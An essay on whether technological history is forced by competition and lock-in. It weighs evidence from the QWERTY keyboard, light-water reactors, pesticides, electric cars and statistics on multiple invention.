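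Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, offered a more careful version in 2015, which he called "military–economic adaptationism". In his account, economic and military competition confine societies to a limited set of paths, because those that stray too far fall behind. The main condition he attached is scale. Competition dominates over centuries and across many states, but the quarrels and preferences of particular people explain far more about a single firm, city or decade. Dafoe also treated competition as one case of a broader selection process that other forces can drive. Culture and politics have more influence where rivalry is weak.

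Competitive pressure varies, and researchers have measured some of its effects. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad tracked twenty important technologies, such as railways, telephones and tractors, across nearly 160 countries over about two centuries. Countries adopted them faster when power was spread among many states than when a few dominated. Milner and Solstad argue that established industries lobby against new technology that threatens them, and that leaders tend to give in when they feel secure but overrule the lobbies when they fear their neighbours. They quote Stalin, who said in 1931 that the Soviet Union was 50 or 100 years behind and must catch up in ten or go under.

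This result is the best evidence for the selection argument, but it supports only the argument's claim about timing. The study measured how fast countries took up twenty successful technologies, not whether a country that refused one would have perished. The result also suggests that the pressure comes from features of international politics that can change. Some of the changes that would ease it are unattractive, since the quieter periods in the data came from the dominance of a few powers and not from agreement among equals. Governments that say they cannot risk slowing down on artificial intelligence are reasoning from the same fear that Stalin described.

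### Dependence on the technosphere

Technology may be largely outside human control even without rivalry. Peter Haff, a geologist at Duke University, argued in 2014 that the world's transport, power, communication and administrative systems form a "technosphere", a planetary system comparable to the atmosphere or the biosphere. He suggested looking at it as a geologist looks at a river basin. From that perspective, it behaves almost autonomously and people are among its parts, though to those people it looks like something they made and control.

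Haff argued that most people now alive could not eat without fertiliser, freight and electricity, so most people have to do some work that keeps these systems running. The systems, in turn, last only if they keep enough people alive and fit to work. He also argued that a part of a system cannot control the whole if the whole can behave in many more ways than the part can. He expected environmental plans to fail if they covered only human needs and ignored the large supply of energy the technosphere runs on.

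Haff's account is convincing about individuals. A lorry driver who quits in protest changes nothing, and still has to buy food that came by lorry. The account is weaker about organised groups. The technosphere includes parliaments, regulators and companies, which can act on a larger scale than any one person, as the British state did when it got rid of the small coal wagons. People also depend on freight and electricity without being tied to one way of supplying them. Researchers would have to measure how much of today's energy use goes to keeping people alive.

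### Fourteen traps and how they close

Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues combine these arguments in their idea of "Anthropocene traps", named after the period in which human activity has come to dominate the Earth's systems. They compare the traps to seabirds eating floating plastic because it resembles food, a habit that once served the birds well but kills them after their surroundings change. They listed a phenomenon as a trap only if it started out useful, harmed human wellbeing worldwide or plausibly could in future, and had some mechanism that makes escape harder over time.

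Antibiotics pass through all four of the team's phases. The first, initiation, is their discovery, and the second, scaling, is the growing reliance on one new class after another. In the third, masking, people take cures for granted while resistant bacteria cross borders and poor monitoring delays the response. In the fourth, trapping, the drugs become less effective, and some infections may become resistant to every available drug. Resistance already causes more than a million extra deaths.

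Antibiotic use fits Hardin's tragedy of the commons, because the patient or farmer gets the full benefit of a course of antibiotics while everyone shares the resistance it breeds. This differs from lock-in as Arthur modelled it, where a market settles on one technology. Bacteria adapt to each new drug, which creates demand for another, so people are locked into a continuing cycle of new drugs and new resistance.

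The team found five mechanisms that close a trap. "Constraints" arise when too few alternatives survive, or when useful and harmful features are bundled together. In a "conflict", countries or companies each keep defending their own interests because none can negotiate a way out. At a "tipping point", a natural system shifts in a way that takes disproportionate effort to reverse. "Permanence" means that inventions hardly ever disappear completely. In a "scale mismatch", the harm falls far away or much later, so the people causing it get no warning.

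| Trap | What goes wrong | What closes it | Phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplification | Specialised production has little defence against shocks | Constraints | 4 |
| Growth for growth | Institutions pursue growth at the cost of wellbeing | Constraints, conflict | 4 |
| Overshoot | Material growth pushes the Earth past safe limits | Tipping point | 4 |
| Division | Global cooperation fails | Conflict | 3–4 |
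| Contagion | Connected societies spread disease and other shocks | Constraints | 4 |
| Infrastructure lock-in | Costly equipment outlasts its usefulness | Constraints | 3–4 |
| Chemical pollution | Long-lived compounds build up | Permanence, tipping point | 4 |
| Existential technology | Arms races produce weapons of mass destruction | Permanence | 4 |
| Technological autonomy | Automated systems stop serving human needs | Permanence | 2–3 |
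| Dis- and misinformation | Digital media carry falsehoods further | Permanence, conflict | 3–4 |
| Short-termism | Quick gains crowd out later ones | Scale mismatch | 4 |
| Overconsumption | Buyers never see the damage at the place of production | Scale mismatch | 4 |
| Biosphere disconnect | City dwellers lose touch with ecosystems | Scale mismatch | 3–4 |
| Loss of local social capital | Online contact replaces local ties | Scale mismatch | 2–3 |

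The first five traps come from competition and cooperation among ever larger societies, the next five from technology, and the last four from the distance between actions and their effects. The 12 traps counted as being in an advanced phase include four that the team placed between masking and trapping, so only eight are firmly in the last phase.

The framework can't show how often useful things turn harmful, because the list contains only cases that fit. To estimate that, somebody would have to collect useful adaptations in general, including those whose harms people noticed and corrected, and count how many became traps. Even when nobody can undo an invention, people may still be able to choose how many copies exist and who holds them. The knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons has lasted, yet countries have reduced the number of warheads, although a few more states have acquired the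 bomb and some have left disarmament treaties.

### Whose survival?

People who defend the present course often describe it as billions of people trying to survive, but that is true of only some of them. A herder who sells the last trees on his land for food is trying to survive. The Ithaca travellers who took the car because it was more comfortable were not, and neither is a profitable company seeking a larger market share. A state that arms against a hostile neighbour may be defending its existence or only its rank. All of them respond to incentives, but some would lose far more than others by stopping.

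In the example of the 1,000 people, everyone had the same stake. Suppose instead that each act still yields 1, but half of it goes to ten people who sell the equipment. A typical person now gains 0.5 from acting, still far more than the 0.005 of harm the act does to them, so everybody acts. The other 990 people each end up 4.5 worse off. The ten sellers suffer the same harm but share 500 in sales, so each ends up 45.5 ahead and is not caught in a trap. Each seller could spend up to 45.5 to defeat a rule against the activity, while each of the 990 would gain only 4.5 from the rule and would be better off leaving the campaign to others.

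Everyone's self-interest does produce this outcome, but that description leaves out the ten people who have a reason to keep it going. Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues note that powerful actors with entrenched interests can hold whole systems on a bad course, though none of their 14 traps is about power as such. Do the Math's river essay compares technology to a boat that keeps the luckier passengers dry and leaves billions of others struggling in the water. Invention is also concentrated. According to Milner and Solstad, seven countries accounted for about 84 percent of the world's research spending in 1995, and most other countries mainly chose whether and how fast to adopt what others had developed.

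Milner and Solstad argue that entrenched interests mostly hold technology back, as when an established industry persuades a government to keep out a new rival. Who holds power affects the direction of technology as well as its speed.

Belief can have some of the same effects as money. Dotson (2015) follows earlier scholars who saw an antidemocratic slant in technological determinism, and considers how people come to think that certain technologies are unavoidable. He extends the question to "permissionless innovation", an idea popular in Silicon Valley that inventors should not need advance approval. People who are sure that a technology will come anyway have little reason to object to it, which makes its arrival a little more likely.

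### Does a forced past mean a fixed future?

Even if selection explains why the surviving societies farm, burn coal and keep armies, it doesn't settle what they will choose next. Selection explains which groups survive a contest, but it explains much less about what any one group could have done at the time. It predicts the future only if the conditions of the contest stay the same, and several have changed. Early farmers could not foresee soil exhaustion or global warming, and could not make agreements with people on other continents. Today's governments have forecasts, satellites and treaties, though they often fail to use them.

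Murphy himself stops short of fatalism. In Do the Math's first river essay, he says that people had little or no agency on the way here, but he hopes that those who understand the forces at work can learn to resist them, and he admits he doesn't know whether they will. In Do the Math's *Ditching Dualism #10*, he defends the view that physics governs everything, including human decisions. He argues that even so, nobody can calculate the future in advance, and people's reactions to a danger help shape what happens next. That seems right, and it makes physical determinism irrelevant to this dispute. If physics fixes everything, it fixes treaties and bans as well as inventions, and knowing this doesn't help us predict which will prevail.

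A more serious reason for pessimism is that countries still compete. Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues point out that groups have historically cooperated against outsiders. Humanity as a whole has no outsiders, so they expect worldwide cooperation to be less stable than cooperation within a nation. But competition cannot be relied on to weed out the mistake either, because selection needs many contestants and time for the losers to drop out. A single global economy that destroyed what it depends on would have no better-run rival to replace it. Somebody would have to foresee the damage and persuade enough others to hold back. The example of the 201 shows that this can take far fewer than everyone, provided that the members can check on one another.

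## Case histories of competing technologies

Historians have argued over only a handful of cases in which a real industry may have become stuck with a poor technology, and far more over the typewriter keyboard than over the rest.

### The layout that Remington sold

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces the keyboard layout to Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who applied for a typewriter patent in 1867. Each key on his machine swung a metal bar up against the underside of the paper, and bars that rose in quick succession could jam. The typist could not see the print, so a stuck bar kept hammering the same letter until she lifted the carriage to look. Sholes spent six years rearranging the keys from their original alphabetical order. The arms maker E. Remington and Sons took over manufacture in 1873, and its mechanics made the last changes.

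Sholes's QWERTY layout was close to the best possible solution to typebar jamming, a problem that soon went away. Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY*, searched the 145,000 words of Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi* for pairs of letters whose bars sat side by side in the 1873 machine. Kay found 146, about one in every thousand words. An alphabetical keyboard would have produced 5,599, or one in every 26 words.

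The mechanical reason for QWERTY went away because rival makers in the 1880s built typewriters with a visible printing point or without typebars. Some of these machines had the "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row held the ten letters DHIATENSOR, enough to spell over 70 percent of English words. QWERTY's lead was still small, since Americans owned only about 5,000 machines with that layout at the start of the decade.

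In David's account, QWERTY won because of touch typing. Teachers who introduced the method in the late 1880s taught it on Remington's QWERTY layout. Businesses then bought machines with the layout that trained typists knew, which gave beginners a reason to learn it too. Because manufacturers could change their keys cheaply but typists could not easily change their habits, the main makers of rival machines also began to offer QWERTY between 1895 and 1905.

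David concluded that the industry had standardised too early on "the wrong system". He compared it with a later rival, the layout that August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented in 1932. According to David, US Navy experiments in the 1940s had shown that Dvorak's layout would repay the cost of retraining typists within ten days of full-time work.

### The Navy's typists

The Navy story spread widely. The scientist Jared Diamond told a version in 1997, quoted on the blog HisStory Is Bunk (2013). In it, retrained typists became 74 percent faster, and the Treasury then vetoed the Navy's order for thousands of Dvorak machines. Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996) mentions a *Harvard Law Review* article that used the keyboard to argue that pure luck determines winners.

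For *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) obtained the 1944 Navy report with difficulty, and they suspected that few of the people who relied on it had read it. According to their summary, which Dietz (1999) reposted in *The Myth of the Superiority of the Dvorak Keyboard*, the Navy had not matched its two groups of typists and had measured them differently. It compared the Dvorak group's speed on the first day with its speed on the last day, but for the QWERTY group it compared the average of the first four days with the average of the last four.

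If a typist's speed rose by one word a minute each day for twelve days, she would gain 11 words a minute measured from the first day to the last, but only 8 measured from the average of the first four days to the average of the last four. The second figure is smaller because the early average already includes some of her improvement and the late one includes days before her best. The Navy's method would therefore have favoured Dvorak even if both groups had improved equally.

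Dvorak was also far from neutral. According to *The Market Process and the Economics of QWERTY* (Lewin, 2001), a review sympathetic to the critics, he owned the patent on his keyboard, had received at least $130,000 in research money from a Carnegie foundation, and was the Navy's leading expert on time-and-motion studies during the war. Liebowitz and Margolis strongly suspected that he had helped to run the trial. The evidence in his 1936 book was also weak, because it compared students of different ages and abilities and had no control group.

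A better test came in the 1950s. The General Services Administration, which buys supplies for the US government, hoped to raise its typists' output by as much as 35 percent, according to *New York Times* reports that HisStory Is Bunk (2014) reproduces. Earle Strong, who ran the test, retrained one group on Dvorak until they regained their old QWERTY speed. He then gave them more practice while a comparable group practised on QWERTY, to account for the improvement that practice brings on any keyboard. The QWERTY group always did better, and Strong concluded in 1956 that the government would never recover the cost of retraining. Liebowitz and Margolis admit that his study also had faults, but it had a proper control group. David's article did not mention the study.

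### What a few percent is worth

Later studies have found a small advantage for Dvorak or none. Liebowitz and Margolis cite three that found advantages of 2.3, 5 and 6.2 percent. The engineering site Engineerguy puts the advantage at four percent at most. Even *The Dvorak Keyboard*, which repeats Dvorak's estimate that his layout cut a typist's daily finger travel from at least 12 miles to about one mile, acknowledges that the Navy experiments were biased or worse.

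Suppose that retraining costs a typist 100 hours of work and that she then types for two hours each working day, or 500 hours a year:

| Speed advantage | Typing needed to repay 100 hours | Time at two hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| 74% (Diamond's figure) | 135 hours | about 3 months |
| 6.2% | 1,613 hours | just over 3 years |
| 5% | 2,000 hours | 4 years |
| 2.3% | 4,348 hours | almost 9 years |

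If Diamond's figure were right, employers would have been foolish to ignore Dvorak. If the advantage is 2 to 6 percent, a trained typist can reasonably stay with QWERTY, and an employer who pays to retrain her may lose her and her new skill to another firm.

Liebowitz and Margolis conclude that QWERTY is "about as good a design as any alternative". Kay objects that even a 2.3 percent advantage would normally help a product beat its rivals, so something must have blocked Dvorak. His objection has some force for beginners, who have nothing to unlearn. *Time* once reported, when makers had sold only 1,000 Dvorak machines, that children at a University of Chicago school learned to type twice as fast on them. But Dvorak later became much easier to adopt. David himself mentioned that the Apple IIc, a 1980s home computer, had a switch that instantly converted its keyboard to Dvorak, and he doubted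 that many owners would use it. When switching is this easy and people still don't do it, the most likely explanation is that they would gain little. Jane Takes on History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) cites similar evidence from a 2009 experiment, in which no laboratory market stayed with an inferior product.

Dvorak's layout did not exist in the 1890s, so we can't use its speed to judge whether the market chose badly in adopting QWERTY then. The alternative on sale was the Ideal keyboard. Typing contests of the period offer some evidence, and Remington's champion, Frank McGurrin, won several of them, but contests between champions mostly measure the typists' skill. A fair comparison would train beginners on QWERTY and on the Ideal layout using machines of the period, but typewriter buyers in 1895 had no such test to go by.

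David eventually lost patience with the subject, and in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!* (1999) he called the keyboard a minor illustration and asked why his critics did not look at nuclear reactors or pesticide-dependent farming.

### From submarines to power stations

Light-water nuclear reactors use ordinary water to carry away heat. The other main candidates in the 1950s used gas, liquid metal or heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen. Cowan (1990) argued in *Nuclear Power Reactors* that light water became dominant because the US Navy adopted and developed it early, although many engineers thought other designs were better.

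The Navy wanted an engine small enough for a submarine. It cooled the reactor in its second nuclear submarine, *Seawolf*, with liquid sodium, but sodium reacts violently with water and the system soon leaked. Naval Gazing (2021) reports that after 20 months at reduced power, the Navy sent the boat back to the yard for a water-cooled reactor like the one in *Nautilus*, its first nuclear submarine. By then the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, had already given the Navy's reactor team the job of designing a civilian power station. That station, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, first produced electricity in December 1957, according to the Naval Submarine League.

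Light water's early lead in engineering became a lead in sales. From 1963, General Electric and Westinghouse sold about a dozen light-water stations at fixed prices and lost heavily on them, much as the patent owner in the earlier model pays the first adopters to create a market. American utilities ordered some fifty reactors in 1966 and 1967. By the time other designs were ready, builders had experience with light water, and regulators were writing their rules around it.

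Few people in the 1950s would have predicted that light-water reactors would dominate. Gas-cooled reactors looked likely to lead at first, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*, and Britain and France were both building them. Nobody had years of operating data on full-sized stations of any type, so planners could not have known which would be cheapest. The Navy knew what it was choosing and chose well for submarines, but its reasons had little to do with the price of electricity on land.

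It is much harder to say whether the world got a worse reactor. Understanding Society's *Technology lock-in accidents* (2018) states flatly that light water blocked designs that were safer and more economical. But some countries did try the alternatives. Canada developed heavy-water reactors and still runs them. Britain stayed with gas, and the results were poor. Its Dungeness B station, ordered in 1965, first supplied electricity in 1983. France switched to light water in 1969, and Britain later chose it for its next new design. These outcomes count against the view that gas was plainly better, but they don't settle the matter. By then light water had received many more orders, and engineers have few chances to correct the mistakes in a design with few orders.

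### Technological momentum

Thomas Hughes, an American historian of technology, called what happened to light water "technological momentum". He studied how electric power grew in Britain, Germany and the United States between 1880 and 1930, and found that local politics led the same young technology to develop into very different systems. In Britain, Parliament protected local control, and London ended up with dozens of small power stations running at ten different frequencies. In Chicago and Berlin, one company could expand across the city, and the power stations were large and central.

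Once a technological system has grown, it begins to influence the society that built it. A mature system includes power stations and cables as well as companies, trained engineers, university courses, loans and laws, and the people in it need uses for their skills and equipment. Hughes called this "technological momentum", borrowing the word from physics because a large system has mass, speed and a direction. His favourite example was the German chemical company BASF, whose engineers became expert at making ammonia under very high pressure during the First World War. After the war, with their plant and expertise idle, they used the same methods to make wood alcohol and then to turn coal into petrol. The expensive petrol project later gave the company's successor, IG Farben, a reason to deal with the Nazi government, which wanted fuel that did not depend on imports.

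Hughes meant momentum as a middle way between technological determinism and the view that society shapes technology at will. He thought each was right about a different stage of a system's development. Momentum can outlast Arthur's increasing returns, because the people who depend on a system will look for new uses for it and lobby for it even after its advantages have run out. Hughes thought an oil shock, a major accident or a change in the law could still change the course of a large system, though a much smaller push would have been enough early on.

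### Sprayed fields

*Sprayed to Death* (Cowan and Gunby, 1996) examines why farmers still relied mainly on chemical sprays when many experts preferred integrated pest management. In that approach, farmers watch pest numbers, encourage the pests' natural enemies, adjust planting dates and spray only when the likely damage justifies it.

Spraying pesticides tends to create a need for more spraying. Many sprays kill the pests' predators as well as the pests, so a farmer who stops spraying has neither chemicals nor predators for a while. Spray also drifts, so a farmer who relies on wasps and beetles will keep losing them if the neighbours spray, though a whole district that changes together may do well. Resistance adds to the problem, much as it does with antibiotics.

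Financial incentives also favour spraying. *Path dependence and implementation strategies for integrated pest management* notes that farmers don't pay the full cost of the harm from their chemicals, and that chemical companies promote products they can sell. Knowledge of when not to spray is much harder to sell. Liebowitz and Margolis expect the owner of a better option to promote it, but nobody owned the better option in this case.

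Cowan and Gunby describe two places where growers did move away from heavy spraying, Texas and Israel. Cotton growers on the Texas–Mexico border sprayed more and more often until, in the late 1960s, the tobacco budworm, a caterpillar, could survive the insecticides they had. Growers in northeastern Mexico gave up almost all of their cotton. In Texas, state entomologists helped growers plant faster-maturing varieties, plough up the stalks after harvest and spray far less. Insecticide use on Texas cotton fell by almost nine-tenths between 1964 and 1976. Israeli citrus growers had made the change earlier and more cheaply. In the 1950s entomologists brought in a parasitic wasp from Hong Kong, which soon controlled a damaging scale insect. The growers' marketing board supported the work, and the authorities kept aerial spraying of cotton away from the groves.

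In both places an organisation could act for many neighbours at once, while most farmers elsewhere had neither such an organisation nor a crisis that forced a decision. The comparison is suggestive, but Texas also had strong agricultural research and easier credit than its neighbour across the border, and either might explain part of the difference.

Farmers and scientists knew more about pesticides at the start than they did about reactors. Kogan (1998), in *Integrated Pest Management*, traces the ecological approach back to the late 1800s, and in 1914 the American entomologist A. L. Melander described insects resisting a spray. Yet most entomologists greeted the new pesticides after 1945 with what *Integration of Various Pest Control Methods* calls "unreserved optimism", and few people acted on the earlier warning while the chemicals worked so well.

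How much better the alternative would have been is still debatable. The National Research Council's *Ecologically Based Pest Management* (1996) pointed to resistance and to pest outbreaks caused by the sprays. But a chapter from the National Academies argued that high yields and dense populations already depend on upsetting the ecological balance, so it is hard to see how farmers could manage without insecticides. Integrated management still uses some chemicals, so the dispute is over how much spraying farmers could have avoided. The Texas figures suggest that, for one crop, they could have avoided most of it.

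### Petrol and electric cars

American manufacturers built 4,192 cars in 1900. Of these, 1,681 ran on steam, 1,575 on electricity and 936 on petrol. By 1913 Ford alone was making more than 160,000 petrol cars a year, while all electric car makers together built about 6,000.

Buyers had good reasons to choose petrol cars over electric ones. A kilogram of petrol held several hundred times as much energy as a kilogram of the batteries of the day, and few homes outside towns had electricity. Texas began producing cheap oil in 1901, and in 1912 Cadillac introduced an electric starter that replaced the hand crank, the petrol car's worst nuisance. The historian David Kirsch has argued that electric vehicles might have remained in city fleets if the company that ran electric taxis in New York and elsewhere had not failed in 1907. That seems plausible for taxis and delivery vans, but it is harder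 to imagine electric cars with 1910 batteries replacing petrol cars in the countryside. Buyers then also had no reason to consider how the exhaust from a billion vehicles would affect the climate.

Petrol cars then gained momentum in Hughes's sense, with filling stations, refineries, mechanics and suburbs designed around the car. Electric cars stayed marginal for most of the century, and their revival came largely from advances in consumer electronics. Sony began selling lithium-ion batteries for camcorders in 1991, sales of phones and laptops funded years of improvement, and the price of battery packs fell by more than 90 percent between 2010 and 2025. Governments also helped. California required carmakers to offer zero-emission cars, Norway exempted electric cars from heavy purchase taxes, and China subsidised both makers and buyers.

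Buyers worldwide bought about 17 million electric cars in 2024, counting plug-in hybrids, or more than a fifth of all new cars. The International Energy Agency expected the share to pass a quarter in 2025. Fully electric cars made up about 96 percent of new cars in Norway in 2025 and about 17 percent in the European Union. In the United States their share fell from about 10 percent in the third quarter of 2025 to about 6 percent in the fourth, after Congress ended a federal tax credit. The lock-in is therefore weakening fastest where governments have done the most to promote electric cars, and in some places the shift still depends on that support. Because cars last so long, the electric share of cars on the road is rising much more slowly than the share of sales, and it was only about 4 percent worldwide at the end of 2024.

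The electric car had advantages as a challenger that the Dvorak keyboard lacked. It uses the same roads and driving skills as the gasoline car, and most homes already have a socket. Hybrids, which run on gasoline or electricity, act like the converters in Arthur's model. More importantly, the electric car became much better, while Dvorak's layout never offered more than a few percent improvement over QWERTY.

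### What a case history can show

David argued that to establish path dependence, a historian must show that several paths were once feasible and would not soon have converged on the same outcome. The choice among them must also have been unintentional, or made by someone who gave little weight to the consequences that interest us now. The submarine reactor fits very well, because the Navy chose it with submarines in mind. The keyboard fits fairly well. Petrol cars fit less well, because early batteries were so poor that many reruns of history would probably have ended the same way.

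None of this requires the winning technology to be inferior, and David later said that inefficiency was not what drew him to the idea. But he had called QWERTY the wrong system, and that claim needs separate evidence. The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey asked why, if a better keyboard existed, an insurance company with 3,000 typists had not found it profitable to adopt it. David answered that the question was circular because it assumes that markets correct their failures. He wanted the sceptics to prove that the market had done well, since theory gives no reason to expect that it will when increasing returns are strong.

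Each side tries to put the burden of proof on the other. It seems fairer to expect people to support the claims they make. Someone who says that a technology could have developed differently needs to identify a point when another outcome was possible, and someone who says that the alternative was better needs a test of whether it was. A theory that doesn't guarantee that markets work well is not evidence that a particular market failed.

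We cannot observe what would have happened if a losing technology had won, but some cases offer partial evidence. Typists today can try another keyboard, though not under the conditions of 1895. Britain's reactors and Texas's cotton show how the alternative performed in one place, under local conditions. The electric car has become a serious rival again, but with batteries that did not exist in 1900. Where there is no such evidence, a writer can easily assume that a better alternative exists. Mabrok (2026), in *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge*, argues from cases in physics, biology and statistics that science as a whole is stuck with second-best theories. He suggests, for instance, that turbulence may be hard partly because physicists describe fluids with the wrong kind of equations. That may be so, but his thesis assumes that a better framework exists, and an unsolved problem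 may simply be hard.

A deeper problem is how scholars choose their cases, as it was with the list of 14 traps. People write about the keyboard because it looks odd, while contests that the better product won get little attention. David believed that there were many more cases like QWERTY to find, while Liebowitz and Margolis maintain that nobody has satisfactorily documented even one harmful case. To test either belief, someone would have to list contests before knowing how they ended, then count the outcomes.

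## Records of invention and whether history would repeat itself

Case histories cover only a few contests between designs, and scholars tend to pick unusual ones. There are thousands of inventions, and for many of them patent offices and historians have recorded who else was working on the same thing. Those records bear on whether people would invent the same things at about the same time if history ran again, a question that comes before which design won.

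### The case for a fixed tree

Barnett and colleagues argued in October 2025 that history would repeat itself. They picture technology as a tree in which each invention depends on earlier ones, as the telescope depended on lens grinding, and they hold that people discover this tree rather than design it. Part of their evidence is simultaneous invention. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently worked out how to make aluminium by dissolving its oxide in molten cryolite and passing a current through it, a process smelters still use. Ten years earlier, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray had filed papers for nearly identical telephones at the patent office on the same day.

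The rest of their evidence comes from societies that developed apart. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, Aztec civilisation had been evolving separately from his own for more than 10,000 years. Yet both peoples irrigated and terraced their fields, laid out cities on grids around plazas, used zero and currency, and wove dyed cotton. Both also had a monarch, hereditary nobles, tax officials and a standing army.

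Barnett and colleagues conclude that physical constraints and economic incentives have, to a first approximation, already fixed the course of civilisation, and that whatever people choose now, they will arrive at "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order, in roughly the same way". Mechanize gains if engineers believe this, because the essay ends with an advertisement for software engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable", and someone who thought full automation was optional might prefer to work elsewhere.

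### What a list of coincidences can show

The argument from simultaneous invention is a century old. In 1922 the American sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Most were scientific, such as calculus, oxygen and the conservation of energy, but the list also included machines such as the telegraph, the steamboat and the sewing machine. Kelly (2010) quotes their question about one case: "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?" It probably was, but they were asking about a society that already had railways and motors.

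Some discoveries on the list were repeated within a year, others only after decades. Four astronomers observed sunspots in 1611. Gregor Mendel presented his results on heredity in 1865, and three botanists arrived at some of them again in 1900. The 35-year gap is good evidence that somebody would eventually have found what Mendel found, and equally good evidence that its discovery in 1865 was not inevitable.

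By 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton had collected 261 cases of independent multiple discovery. Barnett and colleagues quote his conclusion that this is the normal pattern in science, and that a discovery made only once is what needs explaining. *Classics in Historiography of Science* gives the example of Henry Cavendish, who left many discoveries that nobody knew of when he died. Other scientists made them again, so they cannot have depended on Cavendish's particular mind. Merton (1963) also observed that scholars kept rediscovering the hypothesis of multiple discovery itself.

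Ogburn and Thomas had no count of all the discoveries made in the period, and without one, even a longer list of multiples could not show how common multiples were. Their 148 multiples would be about 15 percent of all discoveries if there had been 1,000, but about one in 7,000 if there had been a million.

Records also undercount repeated inventions, as Ogburn saw. Once people know about the telephone, nobody has a reason to invent it again, so the record leaves out repeats that would have happened if the news had travelled more slowly. That is why Merton could say that even single discoveries were multiples in principle. But this makes his hypothesis almost impossible to refute, since he could classify every lone discovery as one that somebody else was about to make.

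### Counting with a denominator

To estimate how often discoveries are made independently, researchers need a complete set of discoveries, including the unremarkable ones. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several attempts at such an estimate. Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academic scientists and mathematicians in 1966. He found that 63 percent had been beaten to a result at some point in their careers, but only 1.2 percent had already been beaten to their current project. If people are on average halfway through a project when surveyed, the chance of being beaten is about 2.5 percent per project.

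Hill and Stein obtained nearly the same figure from much better records. Biologists who work out a protein's three-dimensional shape normally deposit it in a shared data bank before they publish, and the bank keeps it confidential until then. Hill and Stein could therefore see when two teams had unknowingly worked on the same protein, which happened for 2.9 percent of proteins between 1999 and 2017. Painter and colleagues looked at 3,488 new technical terms in papers on evolutionary medicine. More than one paper introduced the same term in the same year in 5.6 percent of cases, but some of those papers shared an author, and Clancy thinks 2 to 3 percent is more plausible.

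Patents give lower or less clear rates of double invention. Until 2013 the United States awarded a patent to the first person to invent something, even if somebody else filed first, so the patent office had to rule on rival claims. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds collected all 1,329 rulings from 1998 to 2014. Even if every ruling involved a true double invention, they would make up only 0.02 percent of the 6.3 million successful applications from roughly the same years.

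Cotropia and Schwartz checked whether 1.4 million patented inventions were later reinvented. Over the following decade, examiners used about 14 percent of the patents to reject newer applications as not new. Many applicants get around such a rejection by narrowing their claims, so Clancy cuts the figure to at most 8 percent per decade. He doesn't put much weight on this estimate because it includes people who had seen the earlier patent and were trying to modify it, and misses people who searched the records first and gave up.

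These rates measure how often two people have the same idea at once. To estimate how long the world would wait if one of them gave up, Clancy assumes that the yearly chance of somebody else finding the idea stays constant. He works out what that means over twenty years, and the same formula can be run for a century:

| Yearly chance that someone else finds it | Still missing after 20 years | Still missing after 100 years |
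|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 90% |
| 2% | 67% | 13% |
| 3% | 54% | 5% |
| 10% | 12% | under 0.01% |

If an abandoned idea has a 2 or 3 percent chance of turning up each year, it will more likely than not still be missing after twenty years, but it will very probably have appeared within a hundred. The same rate therefore supports both sides of the dispute, depending on whether the question is when an idea appears or whether it ever does. These estimates depend heavily on the chance staying constant, but Clancy notes that an idea may become easier to spot as related knowledge grows, or harder if researchers move on to other subjects.

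Clancy also doubts that all ideas are equally likely to be discovered by someone else. In Hill and Stein's data, the most popular group of proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group, and papers on proteins with more than one discoverer collected 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the rest. If an important idea has a 10 percent chance each year of being discovered again, nearly nine in ten such ideas will have a second discoverer within two decades. Clancy compares knowledge to a tree whose trunk is robust and whose branches and twigs could easily have grown elsewhere. The ideas most at risk of being missed are those whose importance nobody sees until after they are discovered, because few people are looking for them.

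### Major inventions

For *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025), Brian Potter, who writes the newsletter Construction Physics, took about 190 inventions from between 1800 and 1970 from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions and searched for rival inventors of each. He counted a rival who had described a mechanism that could plausibly have worked, made a serious attempt to build it, or succeeded or nearly succeeded. He found a rival effort for 105 of the inventions, or 55 percent. For 72 of them, or 38 percent, more than one person had succeeded or come close. The share barely differed between electrical, chemical, mechanical and medical inventions, and it showed no clear trend over time.

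The broad count is generous enough to include the transistor, which a Bell Labs team invented in the 1940s, because the physicist Julius Lilienfeld had filed a patent on a similar idea in 1926. Lilienfeld almost certainly could not have built a working one with the materials of his day. It was also often unclear whether rivals had worked independently. Thomas Hancock, for example, seems to have started on his process for toughening rubber only after examining a sample of Charles Goodyear's. Potter tried to leave such cases out.

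A rate of 38 percent is further from inevitability than it looks, because Wikipedia's timeline cannot include ideas that nobody had. Suppose that all ideas of this class were equally easy to find and that inventors found them independently. The number of inventors per idea would then follow the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of independent chance events, and an average of 0.89 inventors per idea would reproduce Potter's figure. Out of every 100 ideas, 41 would have no inventor, 37 would have one and 22 would have two or more. Those 22 are about 38 percent of the 59 that were invented. A rerun of the same period would again produce about 59 inventions, but only about 35 of them would be the same.

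With the broader count of 55 percent, the share of ideas that nobody finds drops to about 24 percent. The true share is probably lower, because rivals stop when they hear of a success, and inventors in later decades would find many of the ideas missed in the first. The calculation is crude, but it shows that many ideas can go unnoticed even when many inventions are made twice.

### Inventions that came late

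Barnett and colleagues also say that technologies routinely emerge soon after they become possible. They give the example of GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI trained in 2022, about two years after enough computing power for it became available. According to Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026), Potter has since checked the general claim by using the AI model Claude to ask whether each of a wide range of inventions could have been made earlier, and for most the answer was no. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, and nobody could have flown an aeroplane before the late 1880s, because no engine was powerful enough for its weight until about 1880.

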